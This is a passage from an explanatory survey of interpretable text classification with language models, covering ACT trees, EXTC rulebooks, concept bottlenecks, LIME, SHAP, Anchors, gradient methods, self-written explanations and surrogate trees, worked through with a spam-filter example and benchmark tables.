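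Of the 9,892 founders in the data, 9.9% had succeeded. The success rate was 37.3% among the founders GPTree selected and 15.7% among those GPT-4o selected from a direct prompt. GPTree found 27.1% of the successful founders and GPT-4o found 14.5%. An expert could also prune a tree or regrow a branch with new advice. These changes raised the success rate among selected founders to 40.8% but lowered the share of successful founders found to 23.4%, so the tree became more selective but not clearly better.

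These trees could be up to 18 levels deep, so a single explanation could involve many questions. The evidence also comes from a single dataset and from researchers affiliated with Vela, an investment firm that has its own version of the system.

### ACT against prompts and word tests

Grari and colleagues tested ACT on five tasks with two labels each. DIAGNO is the tuberculosis task, SPAM uses emails, and IMDB uses film reviews. The JAILBREAK labels show whether a prompt is an attempt to get round a language model's safety rules. The BANKCHURN labels show whether a customer left a bank, and a program produced its short texts from account records. Each training set had 600 texts, except JAILBREAK's, which had 923.

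ACT was run with four fairly small models: Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 4B, GPT-4.1 Nano and GPT-4.1 Mini. Two of the four alternatives to ACT improve a single prompt. DSPy adds well-chosen worked examples to it, and TextGrad rewrites its instructions. The other two, which don't use a language model, are a CART tree over tf-idf weights and RuleFit, which learns a sparse set of if-then rules over the same weights. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four models for methods that use a language model.

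| Dataset | DSPy | TextGrad | tf-idf tree | RuleFit | ACT, average | ACT with GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAGNO | 65.1 | 64.4 | 78.8 | 80.2 | 72.8 | 82.3 |
| SPAM | 97.2 | 96.3 | 92.7 | 97.0 | 99.0 | 99.5 |
| JAILBREAK | 90.4 | 91.4 | 92.8 | 96.8 | 93.4 | 98.8 |
| BANKCHURN | 54.1 | 53.4 | 63.2 | 63.0 | 65.2 | 68.7 |
| IMDB | 95.2 | 94.7 | 66.8 | 75.2 | 95.1 | 96.3 |

The figures for ACT and the tf-idf tree come from the tree sizes that did best on the test texts, which flatters both.

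ACT roughly matched or beat the improved prompts on every dataset, even though the prompts stated the task and ACT had to infer it. On film reviews, the three performed almost equally well. A language model can already recognise a favourable review, so splitting the question into parts helps little. Word tests did badly on film reviews, as they did on the review sentences in the CLIPPER experiments.

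On DIAGNO, though, the tf-idf tree beat ACT's average by 6 points and RuleFit beat it by more than 7. RuleFit also beat ACT's average on JAILBREAK, by 3.4 points. Only ACT with GPT-4.1 Mini did better than RuleFit on these two tasks, and its lead was small, at five texts out of 249 on JAILBREAK. The tree and RuleFit probably did well on DIAGNO because the patients describe their symptoms in stock phrases. "Nasal congestion" and "loss of appetite" recur word for word, so a program that looks for words misses very little.

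More training data did not change this. With 1,994 DIAGNO texts, the best tf-idf tree reached 85.5% and ACT with GPT-4.1 Mini reached 81.4%. ACT with Gemma or GPT-4.1 Nano stayed between 72% and 74%, while labelling every patient as having sinusitis would get 66.5%. The best ACT tree therefore still trailed by about 4 points, although Grari and colleagues conclude that stronger models close the gap. Neither of the two best trees was small. The tf-idf tree had seven levels, enough for 128 leaves, and the ACT tree could have up to eight levels.

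ACT benefits from a better model. A three-level ACT tree scored 67.2% on the smaller DIAGNO set with GPT-4.1 Nano, 76.2% with GPT-4.1 Mini and 81.8% with GPT-4.1. TextGrad's single prompt stayed between 64% and 66% with all three. Much stronger models now exist, so these results probably understate what ACT could do today.

The case for ACT over word tests therefore depends heavily on readability. Grari and colleagues point out that the tf-idf trees often split on words such as "our" and "any", and that a RuleFit rule may test whether the weight of "nasal" is at most 0.238. To check whether ACT's questions were sensible, they compared its tuberculosis questions with symptoms listed by medical sources. Five symptoms, including coughing up blood and weight loss, appeared in both, while two appeared only in ACT's questions and four only in the medical sources. This overlap suggests that the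 questions are plausible, but it can't show that the model answers them by looking for those symptoms. Questions chosen to separate tuberculosis from sinusitis might also do badly at separating it from any other illness.

### EXTC builds a rulebook and then trains a model on it

A question deep in an ACT tree applies only to texts that got particular answers higher up. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) introduces EXTC, which avoids this dependence by using a decision set, in which each rule applies independently of the others. EXTC is designed for long documents that take some reasoning to label, such as hospital discharge summaries, confidentiality agreements and peer reviews of scientific papers.

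Each rule in the rulebook has a label, a trigger, a list of exceptions and some examples. One of the four hospital rules predicts that patients who go home with cancer that is unstable or under intensive treatment will soon be back in hospital. An exception covers stable patients who have not started cancer treatment and have no new complications. This exception applies to one test patient, who had a biopsy for suspicious spots on the liver and went home in a stable condition to wait for the results. GPT-4.1 Mini, prompted to reason step by step without the rulebook, identified the suspected cancer and wrongly predicted that the patient would return.

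The ACT tree's two questions for the spam sample would fit into a single rule. Its trigger is that the message presses the reader to click or pay, and its exception is that the message refers to an earlier exchange.

A language model checks each rule against the text in a separate call. When rules with different labels match the same text, it gets whichever of those labels is highest in a fixed ranking. This is simpler than breaking ties by F1, as Lakkaraju and colleagues did. When no rule matches, the text gets a default label. All four hospital rules predict readmission, so one match is enough for that prediction. The only explanation for predicting no readmission is that no rule matched, as with an ordinary label from SLIPPER.

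The rulebook starts empty. In each of six rounds, the program takes 30 labelled texts and looks for two types of error:

- **False coverage.** A rule fires on a text that has a different label. A language model proposes exceptions, and another call rewrites the rule to include them. If a spam rule about clicking fires on "Click here to join the meeting", it might gain an exception for meetings.
- **Blind spots.** No rule fires, and the default label is wrong. The model describes the pattern that the existing rules missed, and another call writes a new rule from such descriptions. Spam that asks for bank details by reply would need a rule of this type.

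Every version of every rule stays in a pool, so a bad edit does no lasting harm. The program then has to decide which rules to put in the rulebook. It searches for a set of at most eight that maximises

macro-F1 − (number of rules ÷ number of validation texts)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. With 400 validation texts, a rule must raise macro-F1 by at least 0.0025 to be kept.

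Each rule's result on a text doesn't depend on the other rules, so the program can run each rule once on each text and store the result. For 30 rules and 400 texts, this takes 12,000 model calls. The program can then work out what any rulebook would do without calling the model again. If one spam rule fires on messages 3 and 8 and another on messages 8 and 15, a rulebook with both will label 3, 8 and 15 as spam. Testing each rulebook separately would require about 8.7 million runs over the 400 texts, one for each possible set of up to eight rules. With stored results, the number of calls grows in proportion to the number of rules, although the number of possible rulebooks grows exponentially. The search keeps only the 15 most promising sets at each step, so it may miss the best one.

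Zhou and colleagues then used the rulebook to train a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, that can work without it, a process called distillation. They gave GPT-4.1 Mini the whole rulebook and a training text in one prompt, and it wrote out its reasoning and a label. It had up to four attempts at each text, and they kept the first with the correct label. Qwen3-4B learned to produce the same reasoning and label from the text alone. The prompt told GPT-4.1 Mini to use the rules as a guide but not to name them, so a reader of the reasoning has to guess which rule was relevant. Selecting attempts by their label also doesn't remove bad reasoning that happened to reach the right answer.

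GPT-4.1 Mini failed all four attempts on about a fifth of the hospital texts. Distillation left these out, but they returned in the last stage, reinforcement learning, in which the small model learns from its own attempts. It writes eight answers for each text, and each answer earns +1 for a correct label or −1 for a wrong one. The size and direction of each update depend on

advantage = (reward − mean of the eight rewards) ÷ their standard deviation

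If two of the eight answers are right, the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. Each right answer then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the reasoning in the right answers more likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the text. Only 28.5% of the hospital texts produced both right and wrong answers at the start. The program therefore draws six times as many texts as it needs, in equal numbers for each label, and discards those whose answers are all right or all wrong. Without this balancing, the model predicted readmission for only 6% of patients, when the true rate was 22%.

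The table gives macro-F1 after each stage. The hospital records come from a public research collection called MIMIC.

| Stage | Contracts | Peer reviews | MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt, no rulebook | 0.743 | 0.789 | 0.517 |
| Rulebook | 0.790 | 0.795 | 0.597 |
| Distillation | 0.817 | 0.821 | 0.620 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.851 | 0.825 | 0.652 |

On MIMIC, a program that never predicted readmission would score about 0.44, so the prompt without a rulebook was barely useful and even the final model is a modest predictor. The rulebook produced the largest gain. The gain from 0.597 to 0.620 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16), while the other two probably were not. On peer reviews, the gain from the rulebook was too small to distinguish from zero. Zhou and colleagues trained each version only once, so nobody knows how much the scores would vary between training runs.

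They also repeated the later stages without a rulebook. After reinforcement learning, the MIMIC score was 0.607 without the rulebook and 0.652 with it. The scores on contracts and peer reviews were less than 0.01 lower without it, so on those two tasks the rulebook is useful mainly because people can read it.

The rules also need a capable model to apply them. When Qwen3-4B applied a rulebook in the first stage, before any training, it scored lower on contracts and peer reviews than it did with a plain step-by-step prompt.

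The finished rulebooks are short, with five rules for contracts, four for MIMIC and two for peer reviews. Individual rules can be hard to read because the program adds exceptions as it repairs mistakes. The first peer-review rule has five exceptions and five examples. It predicts rejection, but its name is "Positive-leaning Mixed Reviews Override Critique". A language model wrote the name, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it describes the exceptions rather than the papers the rule rejects.

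Only the first stage is interpretable by design, because the rules determine the label there. The final model is never given the rulebook, and its last round of training rewarded correct labels but did not reward following the rules. The rulebook is therefore a global explanation of a separate model, and its faithfulness to that model needs testing.

### Concept lists add up scores

Trees and rulebooks depend on yes-or-no answers, but a message can be slightly pushy or extremely pushy. A concept bottleneck allows for degrees. It gives the text a score on each of a list of named concepts and computes the label only from those scores, usually as a weighted sum. An invented spam filter might use

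score = −1.6 + 2.0 × (promises a prize) + 1.5 × (urges quick action) − 2.5 × (refers to an earlier exchange)

and label a message as spam if the total is above 0. Suppose the cruise message gets 0.9 for promising a prize, 0.8 for urging quick action and 0 for referring to an earlier exchange. The total is −1.6 + 1.8 + 1.2 − 0, or 1.4, so the message is spam, and the prize contributed most. The office manager can also correct a score. If the reader really had won the cruise in the office raffle, the manager could change the first score to 0. The total would fall to −0.4, and the message would become ordinary. With more than two labels, each label has its own weights and the highest total wins.

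Text Bottleneck Models, from 2023, had GPT-4 score the concepts and trained a simple linear model on the scores. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, object to the expense, since each new text requires several calls to GPT-4. The earlier work had used only about 250 texts from a dataset. DBpedia, one of the datasets Sun and colleagues wanted to use, has 560,000 training texts. Labelling it for 476 concepts, with one call for each pair of text and concept, would take more than 266 million calls.

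Their own design, CB-LLM, uses a chatbot only to list the concepts. ChatGPT suggests concepts for each label, such as features of a positive review, with one prompt per label. A sentence-embedding model then converts each text and each concept into a list of numbers, so that similar meanings get similar numbers. To get a text's provisional score on a concept, the program multiplies the corresponding numbers in the two lists and adds up the products.

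The program then corrects the scores by setting a score to 0 if it is negative or if ChatGPT suggested the concept for a different label from the training text's. A language model such as RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, learns to reproduce the corrected scores through a layer with one output per concept. Finally, the program learns the weights that turn these outputs into a label, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero so that each label depends on fewer concepts. After training, the model produces all the concept scores for a new text without calling a chatbot.

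The table shows accuracy in per cent. SST2 consists of sentences from film reviews, Yelp of business reviews and AG News of news stories.

| Dataset | CB-LLM without correction | CB-LLM with correction | Ordinary RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 90.1 | 94.1 | 94.6 |
| Yelp | 93.1 | 98.1 | 97.8 |
| AG News | 90.1 | 94.5 | 95.1 |
| DBpedia | 98.3 | 99.3 | 99.2 |

With the correction, the concept model roughly matches the opaque one. Sun and colleagues say that the correction repairs inaccurate scores, and it must sometimes do so, but it relies on the review's correct label. For example, a customer may praise the food but give the restaurant a bad review because of the service. If "delicious food" is on the list for positive reviews, the correction sets its score to 0, even though the customer found the food delicious. The model thus learns to give "delicious food" a low score in negative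 reviews whatever they say about the food, which is an example of leakage. Almost all of the improvement over the first column may therefore depend on scores that no longer match their concept names.

Sun and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how well a concept's name matched the texts that scored highest on it. People also chose the better of two models' explanations. Sun and colleagues report average ratings 1.5 times as high as those of earlier concept models and present this as evidence of faithfulness. The rating task tests whether the names fit, but only for the highest-scoring texts. For example, positive reviews that praise the food would look like a good match for a concept about food. The comparison task mostly measures plausibility, for the reasons Jacovi and Goldberg give.

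The length of the lists is another difficulty. CB-LLM began with 248 concepts for Yelp and 476 for DBpedia. A reader normally sees only the few concepts that contributed most to a decision, but the combined contribution of the rest can still matter.

A concept list can also fail because nobody checks the concepts against the labels before choosing them. Grari and colleagues compared ACT with a version in which a language model picks important concepts and marks each text yes or no on every one, and a small tree learns from the marks. This version averaged 58.1% on the IMDB film reviews, while ACT reached 95.1%. With GPT-4.1 Mini, it got exactly half the reviews right and had an F1 of 66.7, which is the result of calling every review positive.

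That result is too poor to represent concept lists fairly. Sun and colleagues built a concept model from Llama 3 8B's labels for just 1,000 texts per dataset, and it scored 92.7% on the film-review sentences and 95.3% on Yelp. The datasets and designs differ, but these scores show that a list of sensible concepts can separate good reviews from bad ones, so the IMDB list was probably poorly chosen. ACT is less prone to this problem because it measures how well each question separates the labels before adding it to the tree.

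## Explaining a single decision of a language model after the fact

If the office manager asks why a language model blocked the cruise message, the simplest answer is the word highlights, which came from deleting one word at a time. But deleting words singly can miss how they work together. Suppose the program also deletes "click" and "won" at once and leaves the other 12 words in place:

| Version of the message | Spam probability |
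|---|---|
| Complete | 0.97 |
| Without "won" | 0.90 |
| Without "click" | 0.58 |
| Without either | 0.20 |

Removing "won" lowers the probability by 0.07 if "click" is still there, but by 0.38 if it isn't. The effects of the two words partly overlap, so no single number is the correct measure of how much "won" matters. LIME and SHAP, the two best-known methods, give different numbers.

### LIME fits a simple formula around one message

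Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME as a way to explain any classifier without looking inside it. For a text, it works like this:

1. Make many copies of the message, and delete a random number of randomly chosen words from each.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the spam probability.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
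4. Fit a formula that gives a score to each of a few words and adds up the scores of the words present, so that the totals match the recorded probabilities as closely as possible.

The scores are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for the formula g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, π) = the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over all copies z

Here f(z) is the model's probability for a copy, π(z) is the copy's weight, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. For text, the penalty is zero if the formula uses at most K words and infinite if it uses more, so the user limits the explanation's length by choosing K. Checking every set of K words would take too long, so LIME picks them with Lasso, a type of regression that pushes most scores to zero, and then refits the scores of the chosen words.

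The weight of a copy is

π(z) = e^(−D² ÷ σ²)

where D is the distance between the copy and the original, usually cosine distance for text, and σ is a width that the user can set. With a width of 0.25, a copy of the cruise message that lacks one of its 14 words has a weight of 0.98. A copy that lacks seven has a weight of 0.25, and a copy with only two words left has a weight of 0.002. With a width of 0.75, the weight of the two-word copy rises to 0.50, and the explanation depends heavily on fragments such as "cruise Friday".

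The four probabilities in the table are enough to fit a formula by hand. Suppose the complete message has a weight of 1, the copies that lack one word have 0.5 each, and the copy that lacks both has 0.1. The best formula is then

g = 0.41 + 0.45 × (contains "click") + 0.13 × (contains "won")

This formula gives 0.99 for the complete message, where the model gives 0.97, but 0.41 for the copy without either word, where the model gives 0.20. A sum of separate scores can't represent two words that substitute for each other, so the formula must be wrong on some copies, and LIME puts most of the error on the copy with the least weight. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be too irregular for any such formula to be faithful, even for texts close to the original. They suggest measuring the formula's error on the copies and showing it to the user.

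LIME can expose a bad classifier even when its test accuracy is high. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the test posts. LIME showed that one prediction depended on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

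### SHAP divides the probability among the words

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. For a spam classifier, the players are the words in a message and the winnings are the rise in spam probability. SHAP starts without the words, puts them back one at a time, and measures how much each one changes the probability. A word's score is its average change over every possible order.

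With two words there are two orders:

- "click" first: the probability rises from 0.20 to 0.90 with "click" (+0.70), then to 0.97 with "won" (+0.07).
- "won" first: it rises from 0.20 to 0.58 with "won" (+0.38), then to 0.97 with "click" (+0.39).

The Shapley value of "click" is (0.70 + 0.39) ÷ 2, or 0.545, and that of "won" is (0.07 + 0.38) ÷ 2, or 0.225. For a message of n words, the value of word i is

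φᵢ = the sum of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)] over all sets S of the other words

where |S| is the number of words in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i.

| Method | "click" | "won" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting one word at a time | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| LIME, with the weights above | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| Shapley value | 0.545 | 0.225 | 0.77 |

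All three rows come from the same four probabilities, so neither the model nor random sampling can explain the differences.

Only the Shapley values add up to the full rise from 0.20 to 0.97, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They prove that, among methods that give each word a score and add the scores up, only the Shapley value combines local accuracy with two other properties: an absent word gets a score of zero, and a word's score doesn't fall if the model changes so that the word contributes at least as much in every context. LIME can violate these conditions. The guarantee doesn't mean that a word's score equals the effect of deleting it. The Shapley value of "won" is 0.225, but deleting the word lowers the model's output by only 0.07.

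Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values with LIME's regression but different weights. For the cruise message, a copy with one word missing gets 924 times the weight of a copy with seven missing. A copy with only one word left gets the same high weight, whereas LIME with a narrow width gives it almost no weight.

The main difficulty with language models is the amount of computation. Fourteen words give 2¹⁴, or 16,384, possible versions of the message, and the exact calculation needs the model's output on all of them. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) point out in *llmSHAP* that a program that doesn't store the model's outputs needs far more calls to the model, because the same version comes up in the calculation for every word.

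Storing results also matters because language models often choose their words partly at random, so the same input can give different outputs. Suppose the message without "click" gives 0.58 when the program calculates the value of "click", but 0.62 when the program runs the model again to calculate the value of "won". The value of "won" becomes 0.245, and the two values add up to 0.79 instead of 0.77. Reusing the first result restores the correct total, but Naudot and colleagues warn that it can make the model look more consistent than it is. Averaging several runs of each version of the message makes the scores steadier but doesn't guarantee the correct total.

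They also tested a method that needs fewer runs because it slides a window along the text and deletes words only inside the window. With a three-word window, the cruise message needs at most 96 runs. However, "won" and "click" are four places apart, so the method never deletes both at once. It would give "won" a score of about 0.07, the same as deleting one word at a time.

Naudot and colleagues tried these variants on GPT-4.1 Mini, which suggested a diagnosis from a list of 4 to 10 symptoms. Since the output was text, they measured how similar each answer was to the answer for the complete list. The scores from stored results stayed closest to the standard Shapley values, those from single deletions varied a good deal, and those from a three-symptom window fell in between. The experiment was mainly an illustration. It used only one model, and the standard Shapley values used for comparison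 also contained random variation.

### Units, gaps and samples

Anyone who uses LIME or SHAP has to choose which units of text to delete. Naudot and colleagues removed whole symptoms, which kept the number of versions manageable. The cruise message has two sentences, so treating each as a unit needs only four runs. The second sentence would probably get most of the credit, but the manager wouldn't learn that "click" was responsible. Smaller units give more detail, but they split phrases such as "not won", whose meaning depends on both words.

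Anyone who removes text from an input must also decide what, if anything, to put in its place. Deletion turns the second sentence into "here to claim your cabin before Friday", which hardly anyone would write. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes the common practice of inserting a padding token, a filler normally used to make inputs the same length. *Shapley in Context* (2026) applies baseline Shapley values, which replace missing content with a fixed baseline, to language models' predictions from financial text. Palikhe and colleagues note that it is unclear how to choose the right baseline. If the model reacts oddly to broken text or filler, the scores partly measure that reaction.

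In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) instead have a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, fill the gaps and leave the remaining words unchanged. In half of the copies, the model writes something that should preserve the label, such as "Tap here to claim", and in the other half something that should reverse it. They used 20 copies per text to explain BERT classifiers, then checked whether words that people had marked as important got higher scores than the others. On sentences from film reviews, LIME-LLM scored 0.681, where guessing gives 0.5. That was 34% above ordinary LIME, which must therefore have scored about 0.51.

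Mihaila and colleagues treat this agreement with people's choices as a gain in fidelity, but it measures plausibility. Agreement is also more likely because the method reverses a label by preferentially replacing words that already look important, such as strong sentiment words, and because the test included only texts that BERT had labelled correctly. A classifier that relied on a stray header word, as in the newsgroup example, might well go unnoticed.

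Two LIME runs of 1,000 copies each will draw different copies and may rank the words differently. Using more copies reduces this variation, but each copy requires another run of the model, and *Beyond Surface Alignment* identifies these runs as the main bottleneck. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) says that LIME remains popular because it is fast, despite its documented instability across repeated runs.

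Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, found no such instability when they reran LIME on film reviews with a different random seed. But their classifier was itself a weighted sum of word counts, the easiest kind for LIME to approximate. LIME took about a second per explanation at every vocabulary size they tried. SHAP took 0.02 seconds with a 10-word vocabulary and 40 seconds with 1,000 words, and it needed more than 64 GB of memory with 10,000.

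### Gradients and attention require access to the model's internals

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. The gradient measures how quickly the spam probability would change if those numbers changed slightly. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass through the model, however long the message is. But the user needs the model's weights and code, and companies that sell access to a model over the internet usually provide neither.

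The gradient can be misleading when the model is nearly certain. As a simplification, let a single number x represent "click", with x = 1 for the actual word and x = 0 for a neutral baseline, and let the probability be

p(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(0.32 + 3.15x)))

This gives 0.58 at x = 0 and 0.97 at x = 1, which matches the earlier results. Removing the word lowers the probability by 0.39, but the gradient at x = 1 is only 0.09 because the curve is almost flat there. A common variant multiplies the gradient by the input, which is 1 here, so the result is still 0.09.

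Integrated gradients fixes this by following x from the baseline to its actual value and averaging the gradient along the way. Agiollo, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *From large language models to small logic programs*, give the formula:

score = (x − x′) × the average gradient on the path from x′ to x

where x′ is the baseline. In the example, the score is 0.39. The program estimates the average from a limited number of points, and too few points make it inaccurate. The baseline matters as well. If it represented "tap" instead of a neutral filler, the score might be close to zero, because the model may treat the two words almost alike.

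At each layer, a language model combines information from different tokens, and its attention weights set how much each token contributes. One method that Agiollo and colleagues tested starts from the output and passes credit back through the layers in proportion to these weights. It requires access to the model's internals but no altered copies of the message. However, it leaves out everything else the layers do, so a token can get a lot of credit even if later steps discard what it contributed. A user who looks at the raw weights must also choose among many layers and many sets of weights within each layer, and different choices can highlight different words.

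Gradient and Shapley methods suit a spam filter better than a chatbot. They require a standard output format or a known correct answer, as *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) points out. A spam filter's probability is a standard output format, but a chatbot's open-ended reply may have neither a standard format nor a known correct answer.

### Anchors finds words that are enough for the label

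Anchors, which the inventors of LIME published in 2018, explains a decision with a short rule instead of scores. *A Sea of Words* (2022) describes the rule as the smallest set of words that, with high probability, is enough to produce the same label. For the cruise message, the rule might be that if a message contains "click" and "won", the model labels it spam.

The program judges a rule by two measures. Precision is the share of altered copies containing the rule's words that keep the original label. Coverage is the share of all altered copies that contain those words. Suppose the program makes 200 copies of the cruise message and removes each word with a probability of one half:

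| Words in the rule | Copies with those words | Labelled spam | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "won" | 100 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| "click" | 100 | 88 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| "click" and "won" | 50 | 49 | 0.98 | 0.25 |

Anchors selects the rule with the highest coverage among those with a precision of at least 0.95, which here is the third. If the user lowered the threshold to 0.85, "click" alone would be enough. Precision estimates are also less reliable with fewer copies. With only 10, a rule whose true precision is 0.88 would look perfect more than a quarter of the time.

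Each extra word in a rule roughly halves its coverage because of how the program makes the copies, so a coverage of 0.25 doesn't mean that the rule applies to a quarter of the office's mail. Lopardo and Garreau (2022) explain in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* that choosing the highest coverage is therefore the same as choosing the shortest rule.

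Cesarini and colleagues measured coverage on actual film reviews, half of which were positive. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the average rule applied to 7% of the reviews and was correct for 65% of those. So a rule that holds for 95% of the damaged copies of one review may do little better than guessing on other reviews.

Lopardo and Garreau tested Anchors on a toy classifier that labels a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good". When "very" appeared four times, Anchors included it in the rule. When it appeared five times, Anchors left it out, although the classifier still required it. This happens because Anchors decides separately for each occurrence of a word whether to replace it with a placeholder, with a probability of one half. With four occurrences, at least one "very" remains in 93.75% of the copies of the review, which is just below the threshold, so the rule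 has to include the word. With five, the figure is 96.9%, and a rule containing only "good" passes. LIME avoids this problem because it removes all occurrences of a word together.

### Explanations the model writes itself

A manager who can't access the model's internals and doesn't want to read scores can ask the model for a reason. The paragraph about the unearned prize, the deadline and the missing sender came from such a request. The model can write its reasons before or after the label.

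Reasons that a language model writes before the label are called chain-of-thought. The model generates text one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it, so the label depends on both the written reasons and the message itself. The word "click" may therefore push the model directly towards "spam" even when the written reasons mention only the prize. Asking for reasons first can also change the label, so a filter that reasons first is a different classifier from one that answers immediately, and its reasoning can't explain the other filter's decisions.

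A justification that a language model writes after choosing a label cannot have influenced the label. The model receives the message and the label and generates text that is likely to follow a request for reasons. This text need not describe the computation that produced the label.

In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) collected questions that a model had answered wrongly and asked it to write a step-by-step explanation for the correct answer. When used as worked examples in prompts, these explanations improved later answers more, on average, than the model's explanations of its own wrong answers did. A model can therefore write a useful argument for an answer it did not reach, so a good argument is poor evidence of how the model reached its answer.

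A user can ask the model to explain its decision in a paragraph, in a fixed number of steps or as a list of the most important words. A list is easier to compare with the output of LIME or SHAP, but the model still generates it as text, without measuring each word's effect on the decision. Asking for more steps may produce more reasons, whether or not the model used them. Repeating the request can produce a different explanation, and a single response doesn't show how much the explanations vary.

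Researchers can also ask a model about a feature's general effect instead of a single decision. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) computed SHAP values for language models that classified financial records. It also prompted a model to predict whether a named feature would have a positive, negative or neutral impact, and to explain briefly why. The prompt contained no individual record, so the answer is a general prediction about the task and may not hold for a particular decision.

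### Methods often disagree about the same text

Agiollo and colleagues compared seven methods of explaining BERT's decisions, including LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and the attention method. One of their nine datasets was the SMS spam collection, on which BERT scored an F1 of 98.7%. Most pairs of methods showed little or no correlation, even on this easy task, and LIME and SHAP showed none. For one text message, SHAP gave the most weight to "anti", the plain gradient to "invest" and a third method to "in".

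Agiollo and colleagues' measure of agreement may exaggerate how much the methods disagree. They averaged each word's scores over all the test texts before comparing methods, because they needed the averages to build a global rule set. Most words have little effect on the label, so random variation in thousands of tiny scores could hide agreement about the few words that matter. When they added up the scores instead, they found strong correlations, but they attribute these to common words, which build up large totals under any method.

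*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared the top-scoring words instead and still found severe disagreement. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the top words had the same rank in both lists. This test is strict, because two lists with the same words in a different order can fail it completely. When order didn't count, the plain gradient and the gradient multiplied by the input shared 61% of their top words. LIME agreed with the other methods more than Kernel SHAP did, with rank correlations of 0.4 to 0.6. The two studies give different impressions of LIME, but both found more disagreement on text than a user would expect from methods explaining the same model.

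Two explanation methods sometimes disagree even though both are correct. Lopardo and Garreau built a classifier that labels a review positive if it contains "good", or if it contains both "not" and "bad". For a review with all three words, LIME gave each word a positive score, while Anchors returned only "good". All three words can contribute to the label, but "good" is enough on its own. The right method depends on what the user needs to know. Someone rewriting a blocked message needs to know the effect of removing particular words, while someone trying to predict what will get the next message blocked needs a rule.

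Trusting the words that several methods agree on is safer than relying on one method, but only if the methods differ enough. In Agiollo and colleagues' tests, the plain gradient and the gradient multiplied by the input agreed fairly well. Both start from the same gradient, so when that gradient is misleading, as it was for "click", both methods will usually be wrong.

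## Approximating a language model with a rule set or tree

Highlights, anchors and written reasons each cover one message. An office manager who wants to know how the filter treats mail in general would have to read hundreds of them and guess at the pattern. A surrogate gives a global explanation more directly. It is a simple model, usually a small tree or a short rule set, that somebody trains to copy the outputs of the opaque one. For the spam filter, the procedure is:

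1. Collect many messages like those the filter will handle. Nobody has to label them.
2. Run the filter on each message and record its label.
3. Turn each message into features that people can read, such as whether it contains "free".
4. Fit a tree or rule set that predicts the filter's labels from those features, and limit its size.
5. Run the filter and the surrogate on fresh messages, and count how often they agree.

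The surrogate's fidelity is the share of fresh messages on which it and the filter agree. The learner in step 4 can be an ordinary one such as CART, except that it learns the filter's labels instead of the correct ones, so a good surrogate copies the filter's mistakes too. The procedure runs the model once per message, whereas LIME may need 1,000 runs to explain a single decision.

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) introduced TREPAN, which approximates a neural network with a tree built by querying the network. Ordinary tree learners have fewer examples to work with further down the tree. In the small spam tree, for instance, only five messages contained both "free" and "meeting", too few to choose another test with any confidence. TREPAN would generate more inputs that satisfy both conditions and have the network label them, until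 it had at least 1,000 examples for choosing the next test.

TREPAN also decides where to grow the tree next by giving each leaf a score:

score = share of inputs that reach the leaf × (1 − fidelity at the leaf)

A leaf that 10% of inputs reach, with a fidelity of 50%, scores 0.05, so it comes before a leaf that 40% of inputs reach with a fidelity of 90%, which scores 0.04. A single test can also combine several conditions, such as "contains at least two of 'free', 'prize' and 'click'".

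TREPAN's trees, limited to 15 tests each, agreed with the networks they approximated on 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases across four tasks. The tasks used votes in Congress, heart patients' records and two sets of DNA sequences, not ordinary text. TREPAN also draws the value of each feature separately, which for messages would produce collections of unrelated words. Collecting real messages would be a better way to get more examples for a text surrogate.

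### How much agreement is due to chance

Suppose the manager tests a surrogate on 100 fresh messages, of which the filter calls 15 spam:

| | Surrogate: spam | Surrogate: ordinary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter: spam | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Filter: ordinary | 2 | 83 | 85 |
| Total | 9 | 91 | 100 |

The two agree on 7 + 83 messages, so fidelity is 90%. This is only five percentage points better than the 85% a surrogate would get by always answering "ordinary".

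Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It starts from the agreement to expect if the surrogate gave out its 9 spam labels at random:

chance agreement = 0.15 × 0.09 + 0.85 × 0.91 = 0.787

κ = (fidelity − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.787) ÷ (1 − 0.787) ≈ 0.53

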